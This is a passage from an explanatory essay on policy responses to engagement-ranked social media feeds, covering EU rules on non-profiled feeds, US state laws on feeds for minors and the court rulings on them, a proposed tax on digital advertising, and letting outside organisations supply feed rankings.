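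The duties could also fail in court. Moehring and colleagues don't promise that American judges would uphold them, and a federal appeals court has found that a California law requiring platforms to report their policies on categories such as hate speech probably violates the First Amendment. Despite the legal risk, Minnesota passed a law in 2024 that requires platforms to explain how they weigh quality and users' stated preferences against engagement, and to disclose experiments on more than 1,000 users.

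### A feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act is more limited. Article 38 requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Article 27 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their rankings. As of March 2025, according to Moehring and colleagues, only TikTok and Snap had said anything about the relative weights of these parameters, and both said engagement signals count most.

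Companies meet Article 38 by offering newest-first or other non-personalised feeds. Moehring and colleagues report that few people use these feeds, which are often hard to find and understand. More people probably use them when they are displayed prominently. On X, where the newest-first feed has its own tab, 24% of participants in the 2023 experiment were already using it, although these were active American users, not Europeans.

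An option that few people choose hardly affects the companies' incentives. If 2% of users chose the feed without profiling and spent 20% less time on the service (the average drop on Facebook in 2020), each company in the example would lose about 0.4% of its revenue. Neither would have a new reason to change what the other 98% see.

Moehring and colleagues think such rules may be counterproductive. If people try a poor alternative and switch back, a company can claim that they prefer engagement ranking, even though they have only rejected one other design. The company therefore has no incentive to improve the alternative and some incentive to keep it poor.

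### State laws on feeds for minors

American states have gone further, but mainly for children. California's SB 976, a 2024 law, covers feeds that select or prioritise users' posts based on information about the user or their device. It does not cover feeds of accounts the user has chosen to follow, or most search results. A company may not give a covered feed to someone it knows to be a minor without a parent's verified consent. From January 2027 it must also follow state rules for working out who is a minor. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), a 5 August ruling by a federal judge in San Jose, is the fullest official account of the law's legal position.

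The law bars every covered company from showing personalised feeds to teenagers whose parents refuse consent. A company that complies therefore runs much less risk of losing those teenagers to a rival.

Meta, TikTok and Google asked Davila to block the rules on personalised feeds, arguing that they violate free speech. He refused because he thought their challenge was unlikely to succeed. In his view, content moderation expresses a company's judgment about what is acceptable, whereas a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A company can recommend cat videos because a model predicts that someone will watch them, without having a view about cats. The companies replied that their employees had chosen engagement as the objective, but Davila did not accept that this choice is a message.

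By Davila's reasoning, a company that ranked posts by tolerance or civility would be making an expressive value judgment. A state might therefore find it easier to restrict engagement ranking than to require a particular replacement. Ordering a company to demote contempt for out-groups might be harder still.

*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the ruling as a template for other states, but the companies have appealed. Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the rules during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). California filed its arguments with the appeals court in October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). The Supreme Court declined in 2024 to decide the underlying question of whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

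Critics object on behalf of both companies and teenagers. *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) calls the ruling a blow to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content they seem to enjoy. *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that recommendations help young people find other users' speech. Parents can consent to such recommendations, but a teenager may want to read about something their parents would rather they didn't.

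New York's similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, takes effect on 25 January 2027. Companies must establish that a user is an adult, or get a parent's consent, before supplying a personalised feed. The law also restricts notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline* gives the penalty as up to $5,000 per violation. If each child counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would probably far exceed what a company earns from one child in a year.

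NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and YouTube, sued on 23 November to stop New York from enforcing the law. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026), the group argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech, and that age checks intrude on the privacy of adults who want to keep a personalised feed.

Other states restrict access to social media more than they restrict ranking. Florida bans accounts for children under 14 and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. A federal appeals court let the state enforce this law in October 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law* (White, 2026). The judges accepted that the law affects speech but thought it would probably survive, because it does not restrict much more speech than necessary to protect minors from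 addiction. The same court rejected a challenge to Georgia's limits on under-16s, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). In 2024 and early 2025, by contrast, judges blocked many state laws on children's use of social media.

The Florida ruling offers little support for a law covering adults because it depends on the state's interest in protecting minors. Davila's comparison with a mirror applies to users of any age, so if higher courts accept it, states could try to restrict engagement ranking for everyone.

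A company could comply with any of these laws and still pursue engagement. Florida's law applies only to platforms that combine algorithms with one of several listed "addictive features", so a company could drop the features and keep its ranking. California's definition depends on whether a feed uses personal information, not on whether it ranks by engagement. A feed that showed every teenager the posts with the most replies would seem to be legal, and it might contain a lot of contempt. In the experiment with random feeds in India, users who had previously seen the least hostility saw more of it once personalisation stopped.

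### A tax on digital advertising

Acemoglu and Johnson propose a 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue once that revenue passes $500 million a year. The tax would apply first to revenue earned in the United States and would exempt subscription income. They describe the present situation as a "bad equilibrium", like the one in which 45% of American adults smoked.

The tax alone would not make a calmer ranking more profitable than engagement ranking. In the example it halves every figure, so engagement ranking still earns more whatever the rival does. The tax would have to work by changing how companies make money. A company earning $100 billion from advertising would have no reason to switch to subscriptions that would bring in $60 billion, but it might switch if the tax left it with about $50 billion from advertising.

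The coordination problem could then return in another form, because if one company began to charge while its rival stayed free and paid the tax, many of its users would probably switch. The $60 billion might be available only if both companies charged. But in Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' simulation, advertising was only slightly more profitable than a subscription for Facebook, so a much lower tax rate might be enough to change that company's choice.

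The economist Paul Romer's version of the tax would exempt the first $5 billion and charge higher rates on larger revenues. On 2021 figures, Facebook and Google would have paid an average rate of 30% to 40%. Romer wants the tax to make large companies break up, but Acemoglu and Johnson don't expect breakups to reduce the harm.

A more basic objection is that the tax does not depend on what a feed contains. Pinterest would pay the same rate on pictures of kitchens as X would on political quarrels, and a company that removed every attack on an out-group would get no tax break for it. Acemoglu and Johnson also want the tax to cover news outlets such as the *New York Times*, to discourage them from manipulating readers. A newspaper could well argue that such a tax violates the freedom of the press. If companies switched to subscriptions, some people would lose services they now use for free,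 and subscribers might still get feeds ranked by engagement to keep them subscribing.

### Letting outsiders supply the ranking

A platform could also host posts and accounts while letting each user choose a ranking supplied by another organisation. People who wanted a more combative feed could then choose one without leaving the platform their friends use. A company that made its own default ranking calmer would therefore lose less to rivals, as in the row of the table where only $1 billion moves.

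Bluesky already works this way. It runs on ATProto, an open set of technical rules that other apps can use. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says its open-source GreenEarth software will work across ATProto, so people on other apps such as Skylight can use its feeds or create their own. A research group can therefore offer a new ranking without persuading a company that it will be profitable.

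Large commercial platforms don't give outsiders access to the software that selects and ranks posts, as Gamba and colleagues point out. A browser extension can rearrange what a platform sends, but only as far as the browser permits. Google, which sells advertising, changed the rules for extensions in its Chrome browser, which weakened ad blockers without banning them. Extensions used to be able to inspect and stop requests as they happened, but now they have to submit a limited list of rules in advance. Google cited security and speed as its reasons. Firefox kept the older system, so Chrome users can still get the more powerful blockers by switching browsers.

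A law could require platforms to let outside rankers order their feeds, which would give the platforms less control over what the ranking optimises for. The companies would probably object that the state was forcing them to present posts in an order they hadn't chosen. Their case would be weaker if courts agreed with Davila that engagement ranking expresses nothing, and stronger if an outside ranker could promote posts that the company's own rules demote. Outside rankers would also need user data to personalise a feed, which creates a privacy risk.

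Letting users choose who ranks their feed may do little about contempt, since most people keep the default and some would choose a feed full of attacks. The outside suppliers of ranking also need money. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus, a popular ad blocker, began letting some "non-intrusive" advertisements through by default and charging larger advertisers to be included. A ranking supplier that depended on advertising could face the same pressure to maximise engagement as the platform it replaced.
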